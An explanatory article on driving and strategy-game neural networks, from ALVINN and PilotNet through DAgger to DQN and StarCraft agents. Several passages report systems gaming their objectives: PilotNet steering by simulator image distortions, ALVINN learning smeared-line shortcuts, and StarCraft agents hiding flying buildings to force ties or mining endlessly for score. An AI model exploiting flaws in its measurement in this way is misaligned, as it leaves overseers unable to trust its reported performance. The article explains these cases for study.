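# Neural networks that play real-time strategy games and drive cars from video

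## What it means for a neural network to act from video

A neural network is a mathematical function with many values, called parameters, that a training procedure adjusts using data. Many networks only label or describe their input, for example by naming the animal in a photograph. When a network acts, its output turns a steering wheel or moves a unit in a game, which changes the next input it receives.

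Work on driving networks dates back to 1988, when a small network at Carnegie Mellon University steered a van along a path on campus, as Pomerleau reported in *ALVINN*. Work on game-playing networks has progressed from simple Atari games to StarCraft II, in which a player runs an economy and commands an army at the same time. The two areas share most of their methods. The best-known strategy-game agents received data from the game's software instead of images of the screen, although popular accounts often describe both driving and game-playing networks as learning from video.

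### The control loop and the policy

All of these systems run a loop in which the network receives an observation and computes an action, the car or game carries out the action, and the network receives a new observation of the changed situation. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes this loop for an agent (a program that acts) playing Atari 2600 games from the screen. At time step t, the agent receives an image xₜ and picks an action aₜ from the game's legal moves. The emulator, software that reproduces the old console, applies the action and updates its internal state, which the agent cannot access. It then returns a reward rₜ, the change in the score, and the next image xₜ₊₁.

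One image rarely contains everything that matters. A still picture of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving. In traffic, a parked car and a car pulling away can look identical in a single frame, and a lorry can hide a pedestrian who was in plain view a second earlier. Mnih and colleagues therefore defined the agent's situation at time t as the whole sequence of images and actions so far:

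sₜ = x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, xₜ

A policy is a function from a history of observations to a probability for each possible next action. It is written π(aₜ | sₜ; θ), where θ stands for the network's parameters. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) used this definition in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* for OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2.

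No practical network takes in an unlimited history, so engineers approximate it. The Atari agent received the last four frames stacked together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a network can infer motion from several frames that a single frame doesn't show. OpenAI Five used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries a set of numbers forward from each step to the next. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, also used an LSTM (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

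The early driving networks had almost no memory. ALVINN passed only one value from each image to the next, which indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes PilotNet, a network that had no memory and computed each steering command from a single image. One image can be enough for following a lane, where the shape of the road largely determines the steering, but it would not be enough for judging the speed of the car in front.

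The loop also has to run in real time. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. AlphaStar set the delay before its own next observation, which averaged 370 milliseconds, so it could react late to unexpected events.

### Two ways to train a policy

Behaviour cloning is supervised training on recordings of an expert, usually a human. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, give its loss in a form equivalent to this:

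L(θ) = E[ ℓ(π(s; θ), a) ], with (s, a) drawn from D

D is the set of recordings, s is a recorded situation, and a is the action the expert took in it. π(s; θ) is the action the network proposes for that situation, ℓ measures the distance between the two actions, and E is the average over the recordings. Training adjusts θ to make L small.

For PilotNet, a was 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius in metres. Bojarski and colleagues used 1/r rather than r because the radius becomes infinite on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns. The loss ℓ was the squared difference between the network's value of 1/r and the human driver's. If the human took a bend with a radius of 50 metres (1/r = 0.02) and the network proposed 100 metres (1/r = 0.01), the difference would be 0.01 and the loss on that image 0.0001. An action in StarCraft II is a set of choices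 among discrete options, so in AlphaStar's supervised stage the loss measured how far the network's probabilities were from the human player's choice.

Behaviour cloning is simple and does not require a definition of good driving, but it treats each recorded situation as independent of the others. When the network is in control, each action affects the next situation, so small errors can compound.

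Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a reward. The quantity of interest is the return, the sum of all rewards from time t until the game ends at time T:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ·r(T)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. The objective is to find the parameters that maximise the expected return:

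J(θ) = E[R₁], averaged over games that the policy itself plays

Reinforcement learning differs from behaviour cloning mainly in its training data. Cloning uses a fixed dataset D, but in reinforcement learning each change to the policy also changes the data, because a better player reaches situations that a worse one never did.

AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with the discount factor γ set to 1 so that a late win counted as much as an early one. Berner and colleagues also gave smaller rewards for events during the game, such as collecting resources, and found these important for successful training.

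Chen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, needs far more data than imitation and an environment where unsafe actions are permissible. Almost all the driving papers they found that used it did so only in simulation. The two methods also combine well. AlphaStar, for example, began with behaviour cloning and continued with reinforcement learning.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

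An open-loop test replays recorded expert data and measures how closely a policy's output matches it. In a closed-loop test, the policy acts, and each scene it sees results from its earlier actions, including its errors. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) makes this distinction and regards the closed-loop test as the more faithful measure of driving.

PilotNet's simulator shows how to close the loop even with recorded video. It worked as follows:

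- The simulator sent the first frame of a recorded drive to the network, which returned a steering command.
- A mathematical model of the vehicle used that command to compute the car's new position and direction.
- The simulator shifted and rotated the next recorded frame so that it approximated the view from the new position, and sent it to the network.
- If the virtual car drifted more than one metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back.

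In an open-loop test on the same video, the network would receive the next frame of the human's drive whatever it answered. Even if its steering would have taken the car off the road, it would still receive pictures from the middle of the lane. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop tests therefore cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them. These tests are still widely used because they take few resources and are repeatable.

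*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven driving networks that had both open-loop and closed-loop scores. The open-loop score was the distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path. The closed-loop score came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, and combined the share of each route completed with penalties for infractions. UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven (0.73) but the second-lowest driving score (37.72 out of 100). Hydra-NeXt had a larger error (0.92) and the best driving score (65.89). The rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. Seven networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these results don't support choosing a driving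 system by its path error.

Wang and colleagues found a much closer match (0.90, across eight networks) for an open-loop score that checks the predicted path for collisions, road departures and progress. The closeness of the match therefore depends a good deal on what the open-loop test measures.

Some closed-loop testing takes place on public roads. Bojarski and colleagues put PilotNet on them after its simulator tests, and companies with fleets can do the same. *Comfortably Stuck* states that safety confines closed-loop testing to simulation, which describes research benchmarks better than the field as a whole.

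### Two senses of "end-to-end"

Engineers usually build a self-driving car as a pipeline of separate modules. One detects objects, another predicts where they will go, a third plans a path and a fourth turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can inspect each module to find the faulty one. However, each module has its own training target, so a detector with an excellent score may still miss the one object that matters for the plan. Errors in one module also affect the modules after it. End-to-end training is a response to these problems, and the term has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

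In the narrow sense, acting from video means that a single network takes in sensor data and outputs only controls. PilotNet is the standard example. Its designers gave it no labels for lane markings or other cars, and they wrote that the layers that extract features could not be clearly separated from the layers that steer.

In the broad sense of "end-to-end", a system keeps several modules but trains them jointly for the driving goal. Chen and colleagues define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program from raw sensor data to a plan or to controls. "Differentiable" means that training can trace an error in the final plan back through every module and adjust all of them. Such a program may still produce readable intermediate outputs. UniAD, for example, detects and tracks objects, draws a map and predicts motion before planning. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*,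 Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that what matters is whether a system's structure is learned, supervised and tested in support of safe planning, not whether the system has structure.

Claims about one sense of "end-to-end" do not carry over to the other. For example, an engineer can look for a missed pedestrian in UniAD's intermediate outputs but not in PilotNet's. Vinyals and colleagues also call AlphaStar end-to-end. Its single network did learn the whole mapping from input to action, but the input was a list of already identified units, so the network never had to recognise objects in an image.

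### Strategy games and battle arenas

In a real-time strategy game such as StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather the resources needed for buildings, soldiers and new technology, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Both sides act continuously, rather than in turns, for around ten minutes, and each may control hundreds of units. Players can see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout their opponent. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

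A multiplayer online battle arena, such as Dota 2 or League of Legends, keeps the continuous action and hidden map of a real-time strategy game but removes most of the economy and the army. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners, and each player normally controls one character, which grows stronger during the game. In Dota 2, a team wins by destroying the ancient, a structure in the enemy base. The boundary between the genres is loose. Berner and colleagues call Dota 2 a real-time strategy game, whereas Vinyals and colleagues describe it as a team game that shares some of the difficulties of real-time strategy.

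### What the systems received as input

The table compares the inputs of the main systems. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) presents a more recent agent that plays three-dimensional games from the screen. The last row describes a type of system rather than a particular car.

| System | Input at each step | Images? | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN (1988) | 30×32 camera image, 8×32 laser range image, one value on road brightness | Yes, plus laser | One of 45 directions | Pomerleau |
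| PilotNet (2016) | One image from a front-facing camera | Yes | Steering (1/r) | Bojarski and colleagues |
| Atari agent (2013) | Last four screens, in grey, 84×84 pixels each | Yes | Estimated value of each of 4 to 18 actions | Mnih and colleagues |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | About 16,000 values, such as the health and position of units | No | One of 8,000 to 80,000 actions | Berner and colleagues |
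| AlphaStar (2019) | List of up to 512 units and objects, 128×128 map of game properties, game statistics | No | Action type, units, target, time of next observation | Vinyals and colleagues |
| SIMA 2 (2025) | Colour video frames at 720p, text instructions | Yes | Keyboard and mouse commands, text | *SIMA 2* |
| Camera-only driving network (2020s) | Images from one or more cameras; may add the car's own motion and a route command | Yes | Controls or a planned path | Guan and colleagues |

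OpenAI Five and AlphaStar received data about the game state instead of video. AlphaStar's map was a grid like an image, but its cells held facts such as terrain height and unit ownership rather than colours. An earlier version of OpenAI Five read the game state through an interface supplied by Valve, the publisher of Dota 2, as a list of 20,000 numbers, according to OpenAI.

Berner and colleagues left out the pixels because they wanted to study planning rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation many times over. They did not think this distorted the comparison with human players much, though they conceded that the network received all the available information at once, while a human has to click around the map to find it. AlphaStar's input also included some facts that a human must remember or work out, such as an opponent's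 armour upgrades. Wins over professionals are therefore evidence about strategy and control, but little evidence about whether a network could have done the same from the screen.

### How games and roads differ for a learner

An agent that plays a game can train in the game itself. Vinyals and colleagues ran 16,000 StarCraft II matches at once for each agent in training, and every match followed exactly the rules that the finished agent would face. A driving simulator has to imitate traffic, sensors and the physics of the vehicle, and Chen and colleagues warn that results from simulation do not necessarily hold in the real world.

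Games also come with a clear reward, the score or the winner, even if designers add other signals to speed up learning. Driving has no equivalent measure, so researchers typically reward progress and penalise collisions. According to Chen and colleagues, such simple rewards can encourage risky behaviour. Too much caution can also lower a network's score. Wang and colleagues compared eight networks and found that SafeDrive had the best collision score but came only fifth in closed-loop driving, which they attributed to penalties for going too slowly.

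The two domains differ most in the consequences of error. OpenAI Five lost 42 of 7,257 games against the public, or about 0.6%, without harming anyone, but a car that failed on the same share of its journeys would be unfit for the road.

Recordings of people playing strategy games and driving are plentiful. AlphaStar's designers had 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, with the exact state and action at every step. OpenAI Five needed no human games and learned by playing against current and older copies of itself. PilotNet's designers had about 72 hours of driving, and human drivers could supply far more. But careful drivers seldom drift out of their lane, so ordinary recordings contain few examples of how to get back into it.

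## The first networks that steered a car from a camera, 1988–2016

Pomerleau described this shortage of recovery examples in 1988, when he presented ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). The engineers who built two later systems, an off-road robot named DAVE and NVIDIA's PilotNet, also faced it.

### ALVINN's first version

ALVINN steered the Navlab, a Chevrolet van carrying computers, a camera and a laser range finder. The 1988 network's 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, each of which combined all the inputs using its own weights. The hidden units fed 45 outputs for steering directions and one that gave a brightness value for the next image. The network had about 37,000 adjustable weights.

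For each training image, Pomerleau defined the correct steering direction as the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. He set the network's target output to 1.00 for that direction, 0.89 for the directions on either side of it, 0.61 for the next pair, and so on down to zero. Giving the neighbouring directions partial values instead of zero meant that a slightly different view of the road required only a slightly different output, which made the task easier to learn.

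ALVINN learned from 1,200 computer-drawn images of roads, because real images would have had to cover many roads and kinds of weather, and a change in the camera's angle would have made them useless. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing system at the same university had driven the path about as accurately and twice as fast, but it had taken many months to develop, while ALVINN's training took half an hour.

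At a fork, the network could output two directions at once, one for each branch, and the van's steering then swung between them. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a network trained on drawn roads with gentle bends failed when the real road had a sharp one. Drawing realistic multi-lane roads would have required a far more complicated program.

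### Learning from a human driver

Pomerleau's next version learned while a person drove the van. The network's input was the current camera image, and its training target was the person's steering direction. This version was also much smaller, with 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 steering directions, or about 5,000 weights. Pomerleau explained in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that he had found the camera alone was enough for following a road.

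Training the network while a person drove had two problems. The driver's steering gave it no examples of how to recover after drifting off course, and after a long straight stretch the network lost what it had learned about curves and steered straight everywhere.

In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau rejects the remedy of having the driver swerve on purpose. Someone would have to switch off the learning each time the van left the centre and switch it on again for the return, or the network would learn to swerve off the road as well. Swerving would also be dangerous in traffic.

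Instead, he made the missing images in software. From each camera image, the program computed 14 more, showing the view as if the van were up to 0.6 metres to one side and up to six degrees off course. It treated the ground as flat, worked out which point on the ground each pixel of the new image would show, and copied the colour of that point from the original.

Each new image also needed a new steering label, since the driver's own steering was right only for the van's real position. Pomerleau computed the label as the turn that would take the displaced van to the point the driver was heading for:

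r = (l² + d²) / (2d)

Here r is the radius of the turn, l is the distance to a point ahead, and d is how far to the side of that point the van would end up if it drove straight. Suppose the driver is going straight, the new image places the van half a metre too far right, and l is 20 metres. Then r = (400 + 0.25) / 1, or about 400 metres, which is a gentle turn to the left. He set l to the distance the van would cover in two to three seconds.

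The program kept a buffer of 200 images and replaced 15 at a time so that long straight stretches would not dominate its training. The later version chose the replacements to balance left and right turns. Training took about five minutes of driving.

Pomerleau tested these measures on 100 metres of bicycle path. Three networks trained on the same number of images from another part of the path, which ended in a long right turn:

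- With camera images alone, the van soon drove off the right side of the path.
- With shifted and rotated images added, it stayed on the path but averaged 28.9 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm.
- With the buffer as well, it averaged 2.7 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 14.8 cm.

He attributed the first failure to the right turn at the end of training, so the test is better evidence for varied training data in general than for recovery examples in particular.

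ALVINN eventually drove on highways. Pomerleau (1992) reports in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* that a network trained on two miles of highway drove 21.2 miles (34 km) at up to 55 miles per hour. Four minutes of training included few or no passing cars, and a passing car could make the steering erratic, so he added artificial examples of such rare events. Each network handled only one kind of road. Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), attributes the networks' fast learning and reliable driving to this narrowness.

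### Shortcuts in the training images

ALVINN's networks used whatever in the image correlated with the correct steering, even if it wasn't the road. Pomerleau trained one on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. The network drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, the van swerved from side to side. He examined the hidden units and found that they responded strongly to the ditch and only weakly to the road.

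The artificial images also introduced a shortcut. A shifted image includes a strip of ground that the camera never recorded, and the program at first filled it by copying the nearest known pixels. This smeared the painted line at the edge of the road sideways. The length of the smear and the correct steering both depended on the size of the shift, so the network learned to steer by the smear, which is absent from real camera images. Pomerleau changed the program to extend lines in the direction of travel. On 100 real test images, the average steering error fell from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

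### DAVE

DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle) began in 2003 as a six-month project for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The vehicle was a 50 cm-long radio-controlled truck with two forward-facing cameras, and a separate computer did the processing. *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, by LeCun, Muller and colleagues, describes how an operator wearing video goggles drove the truck through parks, gardens and building sites. The operator went straight until an obstacle was close, then steered around it. These drives produced 95,000 pairs of images for training.

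DAVE used a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and applies the same weights at every position. A filter that learns to detect edges in one place can then detect edges anywhere in the image, so the network needs fewer weights and less data. The first layer had 276 parameters and the whole network had about 72,000, although its images were much larger than ALVINN's.

On test images, the network's choice of left, straight or right differed from the operator's 35.8% of the time. LeCun and colleagues caution that this was not a crash rate, because passing an obstacle on either side may be equally safe, and a turn that starts slightly early still counts as an error. The robot still drove poorly, averaging about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings, according to Bojarski and colleagues.

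DAVE chose each steering command from a pair of images taken at the same moment. LeCun and colleagues left out earlier frames because a network could use them to work out the current rate of turn. Drivers change their steering slowly, so that rate is an excellent guide to the next command, and the team expected that the network would just repeat the current turn and send the robot round in circles. Researchers later studied this type of failure under the name causal confusion.

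### PilotNet

In 2015, two of DAVE's engineers, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined NVIDIA to try the same approach on public roads. They first called the resulting system DAVE-2, but had renamed it PilotNet by the time of *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017).

Three cameras behind the windscreen recorded the training data, but the finished network used only the centre one. The left and right cameras supplied images from two off-centre positions. For other positions, and for all rotations, Bojarski and colleagues transformed the image from the nearest camera, again assuming that the ground was flat. They chose the size of each shift and rotation at random, with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers. They labelled each of these images with the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction within two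 seconds.

The network needed to train on both shifted and rotated images. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe an early trial in which a network trained only on shifted images steered a small wheeled robot. The robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The team suspected that the network could correct a wrong position but not a wrong heading. After they added rotated images to the training data, the robot stayed on the path.

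The network had a fixed layer that normalised the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It had about 250,000 parameters, 50 times as many as the small version of ALVINN. Bojarski and colleagues started with roughly 72 hours of driving and kept only the parts in which the driver was following a lane. They took ten frames per second and included extra frames from curves so that the network would not favour going straight. Most of the roads were in New Jersey, and the recordings included driving at night and in fog, rain and snow.

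Although steering was the only training signal, the network's early layers clearly outlined the road when the team gave it a picture of an unpaved track. For a picture of a forest with no road, they produced mostly noise. Two pictures are too few to test the claim that a network can learn to find a road without labels for its edges, but they fit it.

On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, PilotNet steered the car about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another. It steered for ten miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, with no interventions. On these early drives it controlled only the steering, and the car's adaptive cruise control set the speed.

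A public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017 showed how closely performance depended on the training data. The team had trained the car on recordings of the demonstration course made in unusually rainy weather. According to Bojarski and colleagues, the car drove worse when the sun came out and failed to stay in its lane after workers changed the fences and banners around the course. Retraining with new recordings from the site fixed both problems.

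### The autonomy formula

Before the road tests, Bojarski and colleagues scored each network by counting its interventions in the simulator, on about three hours of recorded drives. They assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, long enough for a person to take over, re-centre the car and switch the system back on:

autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / elapsed time in seconds) × 100

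With 10 interventions in 600 seconds, the human would be in charge for 60 seconds, and autonomy would be 90%.

That score seems high for a car that needs a human to intervene once a minute. Even a score of 98% means an intervention every five minutes. The formula also gives good systems similar scores when their intervention rates differ greatly. In 2020, Bojarski and colleagues reported that early versions of PilotNet had averaged about 10 km between interventions on the Garden State Parkway, and that the best current version averaged about 500 km on highways. At 100 km/h, these distances correspond to autonomy scores of 98.3% and 99.97%, so a fiftyfold increase in distance raises the score by less than two points.

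The formula also ignores distance. *Fast Recurrent Fully Convolutional Networks for Direct Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2017) compares two networks on a test track. One travelled 132.9 metres between failures and the other, which drove more slowly, 33.4 metres, but their autonomy scores were 85% and 82%. (The failure times in the same paper would give about 95% and 92%, so the scores themselves are doubtful, but the gap is equally small either way.)

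The formula also doesn't account for how dangerous an error was, so drifting onto an empty hard shoulder counts the same as drifting into oncoming traffic. Because the test used recorded video of lane following, the score provided no information about braking, junctions or the reactions of other drivers.

### A network that exploited its simulator

In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues wrote that the flat-ground assumption distorted poles, trees and other cars in the transformed images, but that this did not cause a big problem for training. The distortion did become a problem in mid-2019, when PilotNet's results in the simulator kept improving while its driving on real roads became less stable.

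The engineers had accidentally included some recordings in which the human driver changed lanes. Networks trained only to stay in their lane followed these lane changes perfectly, which led Bojarski and colleagues to conclude that the networks were steering by the distortions in the transformed images. An image had no distortion when the virtual car was exactly where the human had driven, so a network could score well by keeping the distortion small. This worked in the simulator because it transformed its images in the same way as the training program. Pomerleau's smeared lines had given his network the same kind of shortcut.

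To measure the effect, the team recorded the same highway twice, once with the driver near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that steers by the road should take the same position in the lane on both recordings. If the driver was one metre off centre each time and the network followed by half a metre, it scored 50%, and many networks scored higher.

The remedy was to change the network's target from the path the human had driven to the centre of the lane, as marked by human labellers. Drivers wander from the centre by about 20 cm, so the distortion no longer matched the correct answer, and scores fell below 5%. By then, the network output a path for a separate controller to follow, because the same steering angle can produce different paths depending on the car and the road surface.

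### Why small errors can grow

The policy trains on situations from the expert's driving but then meets situations that result from its own. This difference is called covariate shift, and shifted images were a practical way to address it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a mathematical bound on how much covariate shift can worsen the policy's performance.

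Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the average probability, over the T steps, that the cloned policy π chooses a different action from the expert π* in situations that the expert reaches. The argument then has three steps:

1. Until the policy first departs from the expert's choice, it is in situations that the expert would also have reached. The chance of a first departure at any given step is therefore no greater than the error rate at that step, and over the whole drive these chances add up to at most Tε.
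2. After a departure, the policy may be in situations that the training data doesn't cover. In the worst case it never recovers, and every remaining step costs 1. One departure can therefore add at most T to the total.
3. Multiplying the two gives T × Tε.

With C standing for the expected total cost of a drive, the result is:

C(π) ≤ C(π*) + T²ε

The bound contains T² because a longer drive gives the policy more chances to make an error and more steps that each error can spoil. If ε is 0.001 and T is 600, the policy would make only 0.6 errors on average along the expert's own route, but the bound is 600² × 0.001 = 360 spoiled steps. PilotNet processed 30 frames per second, so it would make 600 decisions in 20 seconds.

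This is a worst case. Even a policy that erred with probability 0.001 at every step and never recovered would average only about 149 costly steps out of 600. The cost comes closest to the bound when the errors happen early in the drive. On real roads, small errors are usually recoverable, since a car 20 cm off centre still has a nearly normal view and can correct its position. But Ross and colleagues point to constructed problems in which the extra cost grows with the square of T, so no general proof can give a tighter bound for plain behaviour cloning.

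### DAgger

The quadratic growth comes from measuring errors only in the expert's situations. Suppose instead that ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a drive in which the expert makes every decision, and hand the decisions over to the policy one at a time. Each handover matters only if the two disagree, which happens with probability ε on average, and then it adds at most u. After T handovers:

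C(π) ≤ C(π*) + uTε

In the example, this comes to 0.6u. If the expert could always recover from an error after five bad steps, u would be 5 and the bound would be 3 bad steps instead of 360. If one wrong action can put the car into a barrier, u may be close to T, and the advantage disappears.

To get a low error rate in the policy's own situations, the training data has to include them. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect them:

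1. The expert drives, and a first policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and a recorder saves the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action he or she would have taken.
4. A new policy trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

In early rounds, the expert may make some decisions so that a bad first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach. At the end, the engineers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

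After enough rounds, at least one of the policies is guaranteed to have an extra cost of no more than uTε plus a constant, where ε is the average error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. This error may well be higher than 0.001, because recovering from mistakes is harder to imitate than ordinary driving, so 360 and 0.6u aren't directly comparable. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. The loss of a multi-layer network such as PilotNet generally isn't strongly convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

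Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A simple linear controller steered the kart from an image of 25×19 pixels. With behaviour cloning, training on more of the human expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15.

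In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of Mario standing right against one, and he often got stuck there. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but getting stuck added those situations to the training data, and later policies got free.

DAgger is harder to use on a road because an unfinished policy has to control the car, and the expert has to supply steering commands without feeling their effect. The car would also need a safety driver ready to intervene, which limits how far it can go wrong. ALVINN and PilotNet avoided this risk by training on altered images, and Waymo's ChauffeurNet later altered recorded drives for the same purpose. But these alterations cover only errors that an engineer anticipated and positions close to the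 recorded path. In a simulator, the policy can drive and crash freely, which removes that limit to the extent that the simulator is realistic.

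## From Atari screens to game data: learning agents meet strategy games, 2013–2019

A policy can fail in a video game without causing harm, just as it can in a driving simulator. In 2013, DeepMind's researchers relied on this to train DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play Atari games by trial and error from images of the screen. Between 2017 and 2019, teams working on strategy games gave their networks data from the game's software instead of screen images.

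### How DQN learned from the screen

DQN estimates a value for each legal action and takes the action with the highest value. This value, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards.

Nobody knows the correct values in advance, so training relies on the network's own estimate for the next situation. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. The training target y and the loss are:

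y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ_old), taken over all actions a′

loss = (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

Here θ_old is an earlier version of the parameters, which stays fixed while θ changes. If the action ends the game, y is just r.

Suppose the network estimates the value of firing at 10. The shot scores 1 point, and the best action in the next situation is also valued at 10. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so training raises the value of firing. Repeated updates like this also raise the values of earlier actions that led to the reward. In the submarine game Seaquest, Mnih and colleagues saw the estimated value jump when an enemy appeared, peak as the torpedo was about to hit, and fall back once the enemy was gone.

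Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and if the network starts moving mostly left, most of its new data will come from the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues therefore kept the latest million frames in a replay memory and trained on random samples from it. Pomerleau had used a buffer of road images for a similar purpose in ALVINN. To make the agent explore, Mnih and colleagues had it act entirely at random at first and reduced the share of random actions to 10% over the first million frames.

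The agent chose a new action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between. In Space Invaders, the lasers blinked in step with this interval and never appeared in the network's input, so the team used every third frame for that game. Otherwise, they used the same design and settings for all seven games. They still had to train the network separately for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

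DQN averaged 168 points in Breakout, against 31 for an expert human player who had practised for about two hours, and beat the expert at Pong and the racing game Enduro. But it scored only 1,952 against the expert's 18,900 in Q*bert, and 1,705 against 28,010 in Seaquest. Mnih and colleagues attributed these low scores to the games requiring a strategy that extends over a long time. According to *Learning to Play*, success across a set of 57 Atari games came in 2020, with an agent that used an additional controller to manage its learning in the different games.

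### Why the recipe did not carry over

DQN needs one output for every possible action, which is practical for an Atari joystick with at most 18 actions. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) estimated that *StarCraft II* has about 10⁸ possible actions per step for an agent that points and clicks like a human player. Drawing a rectangle to select units on a 64×64 grid alone accounts for about 34 million (2 × 64⁴), because each of the two corners can be in any cell and the player can either start a new selection or add to the old one.

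DQN's memory was also too short for StarCraft. Its four frames covered about a quarter of a second, while a player who scouts the enemy's base may need to remember what was there several minutes later.

The greatest difficulty was that a StarCraft agent acting at random almost never wins, so it has hardly any rewards to learn from. In Pong, a random agent will sometimes hit the ball and score. To produce a roach, a ground unit of the Zerg faction, a StarCraft player must first order a worker to build a roach warren, and then needs a larva, 75 minerals and 25 units of gas. According to *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018), the game has thousands of such dependencies. People read about them in a tutorial, but a network that learns only by trial and error has to discover each one.

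Even when an agent wins, the decisions that led to the win may have come thousands of steps earlier. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.004% of its value.

### The StarCraft II Learning Environment

In 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard, the developer of StarCraft II, released the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE), which lets a program play the game. Its main output was a set of feature layers rather than the images that people see. Each layer was a grid showing one property, such as unit type, owner, health or terrain height. One set of layers showed the whole map coarsely, and the other showed the area under the player's camera in detail. The view was from directly overhead, so a unit appeared the same size wherever it stood. Vinyals and colleagues played the game through these layers themselves and found that 64×64 cells were enough for a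 person to select and control individual small units.

The agent had to move the camera and select units before giving them orders, much as a person does. An action consisted of one of about 300 functions, such as "move", and its arguments, such as a point on the screen. To avoid needing millions of outputs, the first test agents chose the function a⁰ and each argument a¹ to aⁿ separately:

π(a | s) = π(a⁰ | s) · π(a¹ | s) · … · π(aⁿ | s)

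In the design adapted from Atari agents, the arguments for drawing a rectangle needed 258 outputs (2 for the type of selection and 64 for each of four coordinates) instead of 34 million. The drawback is that the network chooses each corner independently of the other.

These agents trained with A3C, a method that adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs the probability of each action and also v(s), an estimate of the return from the current situation. Training makes the chosen action more likely when the return is higher than v(s) and less likely when it is lower.

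Vinyals and colleagues tested three network designs on the full game against the easiest built-in computer opponent, and none learned to win a single game. When the reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the most successful agent played Terran, a faction whose buildings can fly, and avoided losing by moving them out of the enemy's range until the game ended in a tie at the 30-minute limit. The team also tried rewarding agents with the game's running score, which counts resources, units and buildings. Most agents then kept their first workers mining and built nothing else.

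### Seven mini-games and a relational agent

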